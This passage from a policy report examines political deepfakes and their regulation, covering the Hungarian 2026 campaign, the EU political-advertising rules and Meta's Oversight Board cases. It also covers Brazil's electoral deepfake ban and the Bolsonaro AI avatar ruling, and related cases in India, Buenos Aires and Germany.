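Orbán's supporters accused Magyar of manipulating video too. In spring 2025, while Orbán was campaigning against Ukraine's rapid accession, Magyar posted a clip of him saying that he saw a Europe with Ukraine as a full member, and asked whether the prime minister ever told the truth. According to *Opposition Leader Magyar Caught Using Manipulated Video to Smear Orbán over Ukraine*, in Hungarian Conservative, a magazine sympathetic to Orbán, the clip came from a 2016 press conference. Orbán had said there that he supported Ukrainian membership, but that it was not yet on the agenda and several steps had to come first.

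The magazine did not allege that anyone had used AI, and the words were Orbán's own, so the clip was not synthetic media. It misrepresented how soon he had expected Ukraine to join, though he had once supported the idea. The timing was embarrassing for Magyar because two days earlier, after a pro-government influencer had shared a doctored picture of him holding a Ukrainian flag, he had promised that a Tisza government would make such falsifications a crime.

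### The EU regulation, and the end of political advertising

Until autumn 2025, Fidesz could have paid to promote these videos. Political Capital (2025), a research institute in Budapest, found that the party spent more on Google and Meta ads in the 2024 European elections than any other party in the EU. In the first nine months of 2025, government-affiliated bodies and politicians accounted for 87% of the 4.1 billion forints (about €10.6 million) spent on such ads in Hungary.

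The EU's regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers ads by or for political actors, and other ads designed to influence an election or legislation. It does not ban these ads, but each must carry a label stating that it is political, who paid for it, which vote it concerns and whether the advertiser targeted it at particular people. A linked notice must give further details, including the amount spent.

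The regulation also restricts targeting. Online advertisers may use only personal data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising. They may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or political opinion. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not run political ads. Companies that break the main rules can be fined up to 6% of their annual turnover.

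None of these duties concerns whether the pictures in an ad are genuine. Orbán could have paid to promote the von der Leyen video and complied with the regulation if the ad disclosed the payment and met the targeting rules.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU, arguing that the regulation's definition of them was too broad for it to identify every relevant ad reliably. It stopped on 22 September 2025, and Meta followed on 6 October, four days before the regulation took full effect. Lakmusz's *Fidesz spent crazy amounts of money on Facebook-ads* (2025) reports that Meta said it could not comply, and that Fidesz and its allies sharply increased their spending as the deadline approached. TikTok had banned political ads worldwide in 2019.

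Google and Meta chose to stop selling political ads, though Hungarians often describe the result as an advertising ban. Any platform willing to meet the requirements could still have sold them. The ads mattered far more to Hungarian politics than the revenue from them did to Google or Meta.

The withdrawal deprived Fidesz of its greatest advantage online. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), journalists at Lakmusz thought it was positive overall because it disrupted the party's propaganda. It also pushed campaigns towards organic posts, which the rules for advertisers do not cover. Telex saw the party's AI videos as partly a substitute for the ads it had lost. This cannot be the full explanation, because Fidesz politicians were already posting such videos in the summer of 2025, when they could still buy ads.

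### Advertisements that ran anyway

Politicians and their supporters continued to place political ads by not declaring them as political. Lakmusz's *Despite Meta's ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) reports that 14 of the party's 106 constituency candidates ran 181 such ads in the first 25 days of January, of which Meta caught 19. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) cites a count of 457 ads from Fidesz and two opposition parties, Tisza and the Democratic Coalition, in the first six weeks of the year.

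Political Capital (2026) concluded that most political ads did disappear after the withdrawal, but that weak filters let some reach large audiences. The National Resistance Movement, which belongs to Megafon's owner and makes many AI videos, kept advertising. *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring brief by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), reports that the group launched 183 political ads after Meta's withdrawal, at a cost of at least 73 million forints (about €200,000). Meta eventually classified 84% of them as political, often after they had reached many people.

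Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement Gap*, studied four Facebook pages that ran 662 ads for AI-generated videos, all aimed at one constituency near Budapest with about 76,000 voters. One page, Dog Adventures, supported a small satirical party and attacked the Tisza candidate. The party denied any connection, and the most likely purpose was to split the opposition vote. Meta classified all 121 of the page's ads as political and repeatedly removed some. But when an ad ended, the page almost always launched another for the same video by the next day, and it had at least one active ad at all times for 50 days.

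Another of the four pages, Not Our War, promoted videos much like the Fidesz execution scene. Meta removed one of the 70 ads the page launched in January, 175 of the 233 in February and 65 of the 76 in March. When Meta removed one video in late February, a page created the day before launched it again, and that ad reached 76,831 accounts before Meta stopped it almost four weeks later. Not Our War's operators never identified themselves. Lakmusz's *A mysterious page that flooded Facebook with ads* (2026) found that the page's few followers included the president of Fidelitas, the Fidesz youth organisation, which is suggestive but does not prove who ran it.

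Meta's approach to hidden advertisers also failed to stop named ones. The constituency was justice minister Bence Tuzson's, and Liberties reports that his official page was among those that advertised for months. Meta knew whose page it was and could have barred it from advertising after repeated violations, but it removed ads one at a time, so breaking the rule had little consequence.

Political Capital reported 15 ads for the government's "National Petition" on Ukraine to Google, and said they were nearly identical to ads that Meta had removed. Google did not reply and removed none of them. Hungary also had no working authority to enforce the EU regulation during the campaign, so sponsors who concealed that their ads were political faced little risk of penalties there.

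### What the platforms require of politicians

The companies' rules on AI content were written mostly for ordinary users and advertisers. They do apply to politicians, but with some important exceptions.

| Platform | Paid political ads | Organic posts | Does it bind a politician's own post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | None in the EU; elsewhere advertisers must disclose realistic AI content | Users must disclose realistic AI video and audio; Meta may add a label | Labelling rules do; fact-checking does not |
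| Google and YouTube | None in the EU; elsewhere election advertisers must disclose realistic AI content | Uploaders must disclose realistic AI content; YouTube may add a label | Yes |
| X | Accepted again since 2023, first in the US; false or misleading claims forbidden | X may label or remove deceptive media likely to cause harm | Yes, but X may keep an official's post up in the public interest |
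| TikTok | Banned everywhere | Creators must label realistic AI content; some fakes of public figures forbidden even with a label | Yes |

The disclosure rules for advertisers are the easiest to enforce, because the company reviews each ad and can turn the advertiser away. In the EU these rules now apply to almost nothing, since Meta and Google no longer sell political ads there. A political ad that isn't declared as one avoids the AI disclosure as well as the other requirements for political ads.

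Meta has two kinds of label for unpaid posts. It can apply the ordinary "AI info" label when a user discloses the use of AI or when the file contains technical signals of it. The more prominent "High Risk" label is for content that creates "a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public" on an important matter. Neither label would have added much to Orbán's video, because the caption already said that AI made it. The Fidesz group's clip of the smashed cutout was a far better candidate for a label.

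Meta's labelling was also unpredictable. Lakmusz reported three pages to Meta under its labelling policy for publishing AI-generated videos of political figures without adequate labels. According to Voltsichina and colleagues, Meta deleted two of the pages, did nothing about the third, and labelled none of the videos.

Platforms treat politicians most generously in fact-checking. Outside the United States, Meta pays independent fact-checkers to rate posts and reduces the reach of posts rated false. It generally exempts politicians' own posts, including those of candidates, office-holders and parties. Meta argues that voters should hear what their leaders say and judge it for themselves. The news agency AFP, Meta's partner in Hungary, could therefore rate an ordinary user's AI video of Magyar under the scheme, but not the same video on Orbán's page. Politicians may still lose reach if they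 reshare material that fact-checkers have already debunked.

That reasoning makes sense for an opinion or a disputed statistic. It is much weaker for a deepfake, because viewers hear words that a leader has put in a rival's mouth rather than the leader's own statements.

Most political deepfakes don't need Meta's newsworthiness exception, because they don't break its rules. The exception lets Meta leave up a post that breaks its rules if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm, though since 2021 Meta has said that it does not presume everything a politician posts is newsworthy. X's public-interest exception also applies only to posts that break a rule. The users' notes that X displays under posts probably affect politicians more than these exceptions do. For example, a note under the White House's altered arrest photograph linked to the original.

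YouTube and TikTok have no equivalent of Meta's fact-checking exemption. TikTok's written rules are the strictest of the four platforms', since they also bar politicians' accounts from all advertising. It is hard to tell how well TikTok enforces its rules because, as Liberties points out, the small number of documented violations in Hungary could reflect either good enforcement or the difficulty outsiders have in examining the platform.

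### The complaint that Facebook favoured Magyar

Fidesz supporters argued that Facebook was working against them. In late March Balázs Orbán, by then the party's campaign chief, said that some users could not like Fidesz content. *Facebook Rules ‘Tilt Playing Field’ Against Orbán* (The European Conservative, 2026) reported an analysis by MCC Brussels, an offshoot of a Hungarian college with close ties to Viktor Orbán. Viktor Orbán used a political Page, which according to the analysis faces tighter advertising limits and gets less organic reach. Magyar posted from a personal profile without those restrictions and drew more than three times as much engagement.

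The analysis's own data undermine its conclusion, because the two men's videos had roughly the same reach, about two million views each. If Facebook had been holding Orbán's Page back, the effect should have appeared in his reach. Magyar's viewers reacted more often, as one might expect for a candidate whose party led most polls by 8 to 12 points.

MCC Brussels also found that between 26 and 28 March, thousands of comments on Fidesz candidates' posts were visible to the pages' administrators but not to the public. It saw nothing similar on opposition pages. One possible explanation is that Facebook hides comments it takes for spam, and Telex had reported fake accounts boosting pro-government content, but nobody has shown that this was the cause. Meta told Euronews that there were no restrictions on the prime minister's accounts, but this does not explain what happened to comments on his candidates'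 posts. Euronews found no valid evidence of censorship.

The withdrawal from political advertising hurt Fidesz more than its rivals, because Fidesz had bought most of the ads. But the rule applied to everyone, and Fidesz candidates were among those who evaded it.

Another claim was that Tisza supporters had suppressed Orbán's posts by mass-reporting them. Dóra Dávid, a Tisza member of the European Parliament and former Meta legal adviser, had shown her followers how to report misleading Fidesz posts. Meta says it can detect coordinated abuse of its reporting system. In the best-documented Hungarian case, more than 200 reports had no effect.

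### The Oversight Board's Hungarian case

That case began on 4 November 2025 with an eight-second, apparently AI-generated video in which Magyar rages about automated phone calls. The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026) describes the publisher only as the administrator of a political Facebook page. EFCSN identified him as István Szakács, who had called himself a Megafon "team member" in a 2023 interview. Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions. The company must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

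Over the next three weeks, 209 users reported the video. Meta sent one of those reports for review on 24 November, and an automated system decided that the video broke no rule. No fact-checker rated it, although Szakács was not a politician and so was not exempt from fact-checking. By then people had viewed it more than 100,000 times. The user who made that report appealed to the Board.

Meta told the Board that it would not have removed the video even if its policy staff had looked at it, because the video did not appear to interfere with the political process. It also saw no need for a label, because the video appeared "well in advance" of the April election and seemed intended as comedy. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) gives the comic intent as the reason for thinking that a high risk of deception was unlikely.

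Meta's argument about timing has the same weakness as the 30-day limit in Texas's deepfake law, since parties do not wait until the last weeks before a vote to post deepfakes. Fidesz posted its own clip of Magyar in a rage even earlier than Szakács did.

The argument that the video was comedy is stronger. Over 1,400 of its more than 3,000 reactions were laughing faces, and EFCSN conceded that the gestures were exaggerated and the voice did not sound like Magyar's. But it noted that the joke was about a leak of personal data on 200,000 Tisza activists and supporters, one of the main news stories of the week. EFCSN argued that a label does not spoil a joke, and proposed that Meta add one whenever there is a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public, even if the content is satirical or no election is near.

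The Board announced the case on 23 April 2026, eleven days after the election, in which Tisza won 138 of the 199 seats. A panel had begun deliberating when the Board dropped the case on 12 May because the user had deleted the post, leaving nothing to restore or review.

The video's critics had got what they asked for, but about six months late and without a ruling that might help anyone else. The outcome suggests that a publisher who expects to lose can avoid a ruling by deleting the post before the Board decides, when almost everyone who was going to see it has done so. The case would not have been a perfect test of open publication, since Szakács was an influencer and not a candidate. EFCSN had asked the Board to examine whether anyone had paid him, because Meta forbids politicians and parties to use paid posts by creators.

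### The Scottish councillor

The Board addressed a British case a few days later. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic video of a Labour councillor in Scotland, in which she appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". The councillor reported the video and appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed either the report or the appeal. When the Board raised the case, Meta again decided not to remove or label the video. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) explains the missing label in almost the same words the company used in the Hungarian case, including the claim that the video seemed intended for comic effect.

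On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board overruled Meta and ordered the video's removal. The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) shows that the majority applied the hate speech rule because the video accused refugees as a group of sexual violence, not because it faked a quotation. A majority thought misinformation alone would have justified only a "High Risk" label. One minority preferred the milder "AI info" label, and another would have removed the video as misinformation because Meta labels so little in practice.

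Meta protects some private adults from "unwanted manipulated imagery", but not adult public figures such as the councillor, and the Board agreed that Meta's bullying rules did not require removal. Even for private adults, the protection does not cover a fabrication that misrepresents what somebody did, as Meta explains in *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), about a companion case that the Board decided on the same day.

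Orbán's video would probably have stayed online if the Board had applied the same reasoning to it. The video attacked Magyar and von der Leyen, both public figures, and made no accusation against a protected group. At most, Meta would have had to label the post, whose author had already disclosed the use of AI.

Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reported that the Board also wants Meta to prioritise AI content that users report. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reported that the two rulings came with nine recommendations, including wider use of the "High Risk" label and heavier penalties for accounts that repeatedly share deceptive deepfakes. Meta has to respond to recommendations within 60 days but does not have to adopt them.

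Heavier penalties could affect a party more than any label would, because a party depends on its official account and cannot easily replace it, whereas the operators of Not Our War seem to have replaced theirs. But these penalties would apply only to deceptive content, and Orbán could argue that his caption deceived nobody.

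## The AI avatar of Jair Bolsonaro, and Brazil's ban on electoral deepfakes

Orbán said in his caption that AI had made the video, and Meta left the post up. The caption would not have helped him in a Brazilian election campaign. Since 2024, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) has banned deepfakes in campaign propaganda, even if they carry an AI label and the person shown has agreed. In July 2026, former president Jair Bolsonaro's party tested both parts of that ban by playing a speech by an AI version of him at the convention that chose his son Flávio as its presidential candidate. The avatar began by saying that it was not him.

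### Labels for some synthetic media, a ban on deepfakes

The TSE runs Brazil's elections, writes the detailed campaign rules before each one and judges the disputes that follow. Three of its seven members also sit on the Supreme Court.

Most synthetic media in campaign propaganda needs only a label. Whoever is responsible for the material must state explicitly, prominently and accessibly that AI made or altered it, and name the technology. Training slides from TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso, list some edits that need no label, such as removing noise, correcting the lighting or combining candidates in one picture. Edits that make a candidate look younger or more attractive still need one. Campaigns may use labelled chatbots and avatars to communicate with voters, but may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

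Brazil's outright ban on electoral deepfakes covers digitally generated or manipulated audio and video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a "living, deceased, or fictitious person" to harm or favour a candidacy, "even with authorization". It has no satire exemption and is not limited to a pre-election window.

A judge can order the material's removal and impose a fine, which for online propaganda runs from 5,000 to 30,000 reais (very roughly $1,000 to $6,000). According to TRE-MT, knowingly spreading false facts about a party or candidate in a campaign is also a crime, punishable by two months to a year in detention or a fine. At worst, a candidate can be disqualified or lose an office already won, because the rules class a banned deepfake as an abuse of power and a misuse of the media.

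In 2021 the court stripped Fernando Francischini, a state deputy in Paraná, of his seat for claiming in a live broadcast on election day in 2018 that voting machines were rigged. The case did not involve a deepfake, but it gives the threat of removal some credibility. So far the court has treated deepfakes much more leniently.

Evandro Leitão, who ran for mayor of Fortaleza in 2024 and won, posted a video on his own TikTok account in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to support him. His lawyers called it a crudely edited joke that could fool nobody, and the regional court agreed that it could not have affected the race. In *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) unanimously restored a fine of 15,000 reais. It held that the ban is "objective", so a complainant does not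 have to prove that a deepfake could mislead anyone.

This reading removes several defences that have helped open publishers elsewhere. Intent to deceive is irrelevant, and a publisher cannot escape liability by pointing to a label or calling the video a joke. But the decision came in May 2026, about a year and a half after the election, and the fine was unlikely to trouble the mayor of a city of more than two million people.

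### What changed in 2026

The court approved new rules on 2 March 2026, after a public hearing and 326 suggestions. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) keeps the 2024 labelling requirement and deepfake ban, and adds a blackout. From 72 hours before a vote until 24 hours after it ends, nobody may publish, repost or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. The blackout also covers labelled content and unpaid posts. Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the rules, wanted to prevent unwelcome surprises at the most critical point of the election.

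The blackout targets last-minute forgeries, as the 30-day limit in Texas did. But Brazil also bans deepfakes for the whole campaign, so a party gains nothing by publishing one near the start.

The 2026 rules also affect complaints and platforms:

- **Burden of proof.** If a complainant would find it excessively hard to prove manipulation, the judge can require the publisher to show how AI was used and that the information is true.
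- **Platform liability.** Companies share liability if they fail to take down unlabelled or prohibited synthetic content at once. Once they know that the court has banned a post, they must also remove copies without waiting for a new order.
- **AI services.** Chatbots and similar services may not recommend a candidate, even when a user asks them to.
- **Accounts.** Judges may delete a profile only if it is fake, anonymous or automated. They can suspend other profiles, but only for a stated period.

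Of these rules, only the one on accounts clearly favours open publishers. A politician who repeatedly posts banned deepfakes under his own name cannot lose the account altogether, but an anonymous operator can.

Private messages are largely outside the rules because the court does not treat consensual messages between individuals or in restricted groups as electoral propaganda. The Rio Times quoted Erick Beyruth, a researcher at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, who warned that the wording makes WhatsApp and Telegram appear exempt. A party could obey an order to delete a video from Instagram while its supporters kept forwarding it. The same article quoted Alberto Rollo, an electoral lawyer, who welcomed the change to the burden of proof but doubted that experts could always determine before the campaign ended whether AI had been used.

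### A speech by a man ordered not to speak

Jair Bolsonaro is serving 27 years and three months for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. By July 2026 he was under house arrest in Brasília, and the Supreme Court had banned him from speaking publicly. Since he went to prison, his Liberal Party had been thinking about how to campaign without him. According to Folhapress, officials discussed cardboard figures of him and AI-generated endorsements. Some party members opposed the AI endorsements, partly because candidates Bolsonaro did not support might make them too.

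At the convention in São Paulo on 25 July, a giant video avatar of Bolsonaro addressed the crowd for 46 seconds. It began, "What you see here is not me" (Stan, 2026, *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway*). It explained that it was an AI simulation of his image and voice. According to The Brazilian Report's *An AI Bolsonaro tests Brazil's election courts*, it then described him as "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked supporters to welcome Flávio "with open arms". By the next day, the federation led by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Workers' Party had complained to the TSE.

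The avatar said aloud that it was fake, which was a far better disclosure than a faint corner label. Nobody in the hall could have believed that Bolsonaro was speaking live. Someone who later saw only a clip of the last ten seconds might have, although the campaign's lawyers said the video also carried visible watermarks.

The lawyers called the avatar a "technological doll" and compared it to the paper figures and masks that Brazilian campaigns have always used, Correio Braziliense (2026) reported. They also argued that the speech did not ask for votes. The comparison is only partly right, because a mask shows whom a supporter admires but does not make a new speech in that person's voice. The avatar also said that "the future is Flávio Bolsonaro president", which is close to asking for votes.

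Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court judge responsible for Bolsonaro's case, thought Bolsonaro might have disobeyed the order that silenced him. His ruling also mentioned using a person to support a candidate, party or cause without that person's express authorisation. Bolsonaro might have broken the order if he had approved the speech, but if he had not, the party had invented his endorsement while he was barred from contradicting it.

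Three TSE judges thought Moraes was interfering, because the avatar concerned the October election and so was a matter for the electoral court, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do TSE veem interferência de Moraes em cobrança sobre IA* (2026). By mid-August some were warning that his intervention could damage the fight against false news, as the same newspaper's *Avatar de Bolsonaro causa atrito entre TSE e STF* (2026) reported. Moraes wanted to know whether a prisoner had evaded a court order, which depended on what Bolsonaro had agreed to, whereas the electoral ban applied with or without his agreement.

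### The ruling of 1 September

On the wording of the ban, the party should have lost, because the avatar reproduced a living person's image and voice to favour a candidacy, and neither consent nor a label is a defence. The party's one remaining argument was that the ban applies only to electoral propaganda, which does not include a speech at a party convention.

Four of the seven judges accepted that argument. Nunes Marques, by then the court's president, reasoned that the convention was for party members, that streaming it online did not automatically make it propaganda aimed at voters, and that the avatar had not explicitly asked for votes, according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). The court imposed no fine and rejected the federation's request against the video.

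The judges also set a general standard, which mattered more than the individual result because it could affect more than 50 other cases, as Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported on the day. Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) gives the votes on each part:

| Point | Vote |
|---|---|
| The ban applies only to material that counts as electoral propaganda | 5–2 |
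| Streaming a convention does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into early campaigning; judges must look at its content, language, audience and context | 4–3 |
| The convention video breaks no rule that requires an urgent order | 4–3 |

Under the same standard, synthetic content is a deepfake only if it creates, reproduces or alters a person's image, voice or statements and is realistic enough to simulate a genuine recording. The person may be living, dead or fictional, as in the written rule, but the realism requirement is new. A week earlier, Borges (2026), in *André Mendonça propõe amenizar entendimento de deepfake*, reported that Mendonça, the court's vice-president, was proposing a more lenient interpretation of the term.

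The majority's view of the convention has some merit. Parties hold conventions to choose candidates, and prominent members naturally endorse them there. If Bolsonaro had been free to speak, he could have given the same speech in person without campaigning illegally. On this view, the speech was lawful, and AI changed only how the party delivered it.

The claim that the speech was for party members only is less convincing, because the party streamed it and the launch of a presidential campaign is an event for the whole country. The avatar also did not need to say "vote for" Flávio. Since 2024, the court's rules have allowed judges to infer a request for votes from expressions with the same meaning, and an appeal to receive a presidential candidate with open arms seems to qualify.

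One of the dissenters, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, had explained his broader objection in another case two weeks earlier. He thought that inventing speech for somebody is false in itself, even when it is meant to benefit a candidate, because voters should decide based on what people really said. This is the best argument for banning an approved likeness. An endorsement is valuable because a particular person chose to give it, and labeling the voice as synthetic does not show that he chose the words. Whether Bolsonaro had chosen them was especially hard to check because he could not speak publicly.

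The argument is weaker for a politician who is free to confirm or deny the words, such as the Indian candidates in Daepp and colleagues' interviews who had approved synthetic versions of themselves. A Brazilian candidate who used AI to deliver her own speech in an Indigenous language would seem to break the ban, although nobody would have misrepresented her. The ruling did not settle this, because the court based its decision on where the avatar's speech took place, not on consent. Official campaigning began on 16 August (O Popular, 2026), and nothing in the reported standard would protect the same avatar in an advertisement after that date, even with Bolsonaro's written permission.

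The new standard also makes the ban harder to enforce. In May, Leitão could not defend his fake Obama by saying the editing was crude, but since September a publisher in his position can argue that the video isn't realistic enough to be a deepfake. Judge Dias Toffoli, who voted with the majority, had earlier stressed the strictness of Brazil's AI rules at a seminar in the Dominican Republic, according to TSE's *Boletim da Diretoria de Assuntos Internacionais* (2026), published six days after the convention.

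There was good reason to require realism, because the 2024 ban covers fictitious people and, read literally, forbids even a labelled cartoon character with a synthetic voice. That would leave little for the labelling rule to cover. *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, by Coura, Liz and Gomes, argues that the rules treat similar situations inconsistently because generative AI can now produce from scratch what once required altering an existing video.

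### Orders against both campaigns

A case against an ally of Lula shows the same confusion between the label and the ban. On 13 June Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy from the Workers' Party, posted an AI video on his own Instagram account, with about 727,000 followers. It showed Lula's football team beating a team of his opponents, including Flávio Bolsonaro. The caption called the Bolsonaros a family of gangsters with links to militias.

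Official campaigning was still two months away, but the court can treat an attack on a likely candidate as early campaigning. Mendonça ordered Farias to delete the post within 24 hours, and the full court unanimously upheld the order on 14 August. In TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), Mendonça wrote that satire and harsh criticism deserve strong protection, and that the problem was the missing label on realistic images of real people. He added that a joking tone does not remove the risk of confusion, because people often watch short clips without context.

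Mendonça forbade Farias to repost the video *without* a label, which implied that he could post it with one. Azevedo Marques agreed with the removal but thought the video also broke the deepfake ban, which would make it illegal even with a label. The judgment did not make clear whether a campaign could publish a realistic, labelled fake of a rival.

On 22 September, twelve days before the first round, the court ordered Flávio Bolsonaro, under threat of a fine, to delete a deepfake video that linked Lula's son to the theft of social security money, according to Tarde's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026). None of the American, Spanish or Hungarian complaints had produced such an order against a leading candidate before the vote. The same court had spared Jair Bolsonaro's avatar three weeks earlier, and the new order suggests that the earlier ruling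 had not made the ban ineffective.

After the first round on 4 October, Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro advanced to a runoff on 25 October, and both sides continued to get posts removed. On 21 October, at the request of Lula's campaign, Nunes Marques suspended posts with artificial content on 32 profiles, as Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026) reported.

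The court did not use its power to remove a candidate in any of these cases. Removing one of two finalists from a presidential election over a video would have caused a far greater crisis than the video did. In practice, the consequences were deletion and the threat of a fine. Deletion matters more to a campaign when it comes quickly, and a fine of a few thousand dollars matters to a presidential campaign only if the judge imposes it for each day of disobedience.

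Lower courts handle many more cases. In a University of Brasília dissertation, Azevedo analysed 101 regional court judgments on deepfakes from the 2024 municipal elections alone and concluded that some of the fakes amounted to political violence against women.

### Two party videos in India

India's Election Commission also sets rules for parties that publish synthetic media, but it relies mainly on advisories. Its authority over parties is strongest between the announcement of an election and the result. In May 2024 it told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them, and in January 2025 it asked them to label AI-generated material. Two state parties then published AI videos in September 2025, shortly before the next formal campaign began.

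The Bihar branch of Congress, the main opposition party, posted a 36-second video on 10 September. In it, the late mother of Prime Minister Narendra Modi appears to him in a dream and scolds him for using her to win votes. The video had an AI label, and Congress denied that it was disrespectful. Police in Delhi opened a case after a complaint from Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). On 17 September, nearly two months before Bihar finished voting, the Patna High Court ordered the video removed from social media.

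The BJP's branch in Assam posted "Assam without BJP" on 15 September. The video depicted an imagined future in which Muslims dominate the state, with men in skullcaps and women in headscarves filling airports, tea gardens and public land. It included a warning to viewers to choose their vote carefully. Congress complained to the police and the Election Commission, and petitioners took the case to the Supreme Court. On 7 October the court asked for responses but did not order the video's removal.

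Both publishers were known from the start, so identification does not explain the different speeds. The Bihar video attributed invented words to the prime minister's dead mother, whereas the Assam video mostly showed invented people. A rule about a person's likeness was therefore harder to apply to the Assam video, as with the invented schoolboys in the Philippines, even though it targeted millions of real people.

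On 24 October 2025 India's election commission issued a stricter advisory for the Bihar election. A label must cover at least 10% of the visible area or, for audio, the first 10% of the recording. Parties must also name whoever is responsible for the material, keep records of it, remove unlawful content within three hours, and not use anyone's likeness in a misleading way without consent. The advisory is much clearer than Brazil's rule on label size and far more permissive about likenesses used with the person's consent. If Jair Bolsonaro had consented, his avatar could probably have been used in an Indian campaign with a large enough label.

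### A false withdrawal in Buenos Aires

An electoral court's speed matters most just before a vote. On the evening before the city of Buenos Aires elected its legislature on 18 May 2025, after official campaigning had ended, a fake video spread on X. In it, former president Mauricio Macri appeared to withdraw his party's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and ask people to vote instead for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party.

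Macri's party complained, and the city's electoral tribunal ordered X that same night to take the posts down within two hours. But many voters had already seen the video, and nobody can know how many changed their minds because of it. Adorni won and Lospennato came third, but this does not show that the video decided the outcome.

The video was not published openly, since it came from accounts that normally supported Milei and not from his party's official account. Macri's party blamed one of the president's advisers without proving it, and Milei mocked the complaint. The tribunal could act so quickly because it did not have to find the author. It only had to establish that Macri had not withdrawn his candidate, Lospennato, which he could confirm himself. The decision would have been much harder if a named party had posted a video of Macri confessing to something its leaders believed he had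 done, as the Spanish People's Party did with its rivals.

### Does the court have too much power?

Some of the court's opponents object less to the ban than to who enforces it. The TSE writes the rules, and individual members can order a post's removal before the full court reviews it. Critics can also point out that Brazil's elections law lets the court issue instructions but not restrict rights or create new penalties, and that Congress never voted for the deepfake ban. A US court would probably strike down a rule this broad, given what happened to California's.

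The court's power also goes well beyond synthetic media. On 9 October it ordered the removal of posts by Lula, his wife and several deputies that criticised Flávio Bolsonaro, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda retirar do ar publicações de Lula, Janja e deputados* (2026). Four days later a judge gave Flávio and the deputy Nikolas Ferreira 24 hours to delete a video attacking Lula that featured children, according to Brasil de Fato's *TSE ordena que Flávio e Nikolas removam vídeo de crianças contra Lula* (2026). Neither report's summary mentions AI. In the Farias case Mendonça tried to distinguish calling a candidate tolerant of crime, which is opinion, from claiming that he took money from criminals, which needs some factual basis. The distinction is sensible, but judges still decide during a campaign how far one candidate may accuse another of corruption.

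The judges may have political loyalties. Bolsonaro appointed both Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the Supreme Court, as The Rio Times (2026) noted shortly before they took over the TSE, and both voted in his son's favour over the avatar. But Toffoli, whom Lula appointed, voted with them. The orders of September and October also went against both campaigns, which is some evidence of impartiality, though an impartial court can still remove too much content.

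The court's defenders can reply that somebody has to rule on a complaint before the vote, which the Colorado hearing officer did not do. A court that specialises in elections can hear a complaint within days, and parties can appeal to the full bench. Mendonça's order against Farias was also limited. It applied to one post and left Farias free to attack Flávio Bolsonaro on the same subject, and Mendonça refused the party's request for automatic blocking of copies.

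This reply works better for deepfakes than for the rest of the court's work. Under the ban as it stood in May, a judge had to decide only whether a campaign had used synthetic audio or video of a person to help or harm a candidate, not whether the message was fair, funny or believable. The September standard requires judges to assess how realistic the video is and, for speech made before official campaigning begins, its audience and context. It allows more speech, which people who distrust the court should welcome, but it gives judges more discretion.

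## Germany's 2025 fairness agreement and other party pledges

A pledge between parties needs no judge, so it avoids the argument over who should police political speech during a campaign. On 22 December 2024, two months before a federal election, six German parties promised not to attribute invented statements to their rivals. The pledge made no exception for satire or labelled fakes, and it set no penalty for violations. It did not include the Alternative for Germany (AfD), the far-right party that used AI images far more than any other large party.

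### What six parties promised

The Social Democrats (SPD), the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party the CSU, the Greens, the liberal FDP and the Left signed the agreement. According to *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (The Swiss Times, 2024), the AfD was not involved, and the left-wing populist Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW) refused to sign.

In the full text, SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024), the parties promise to mark AI-generated images, video and audio with the words "KI-generierter Inhalt" (AI-generated content). The label must be unmistakable, impossible to overlook and inseparable from the material. The parties also promise not to use deepfake technology to attribute to political competitors statements they never made.

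The faint grey label on the Republican Senate committee's video of James Talarico would have failed that label rule. Viktor Orbán's caption would also have failed, because people can copy a video without its caption. The deepfake clause would have barred both videos even with better labels, because it forbids the invented words themselves.

But the clause covers only words attributed to competitors, so it would not apply to a fake photograph of a rival in handcuffs or a picture of invented criminals. Some of the general promises could fill the gap. The parties renounced personal disparagement and attacks on people close to a politician, which would have covered the Spanish People's Party's fake confession by the prime minister's wife. They also agreed not to use deliberately false information from third parties, and to help correct it.

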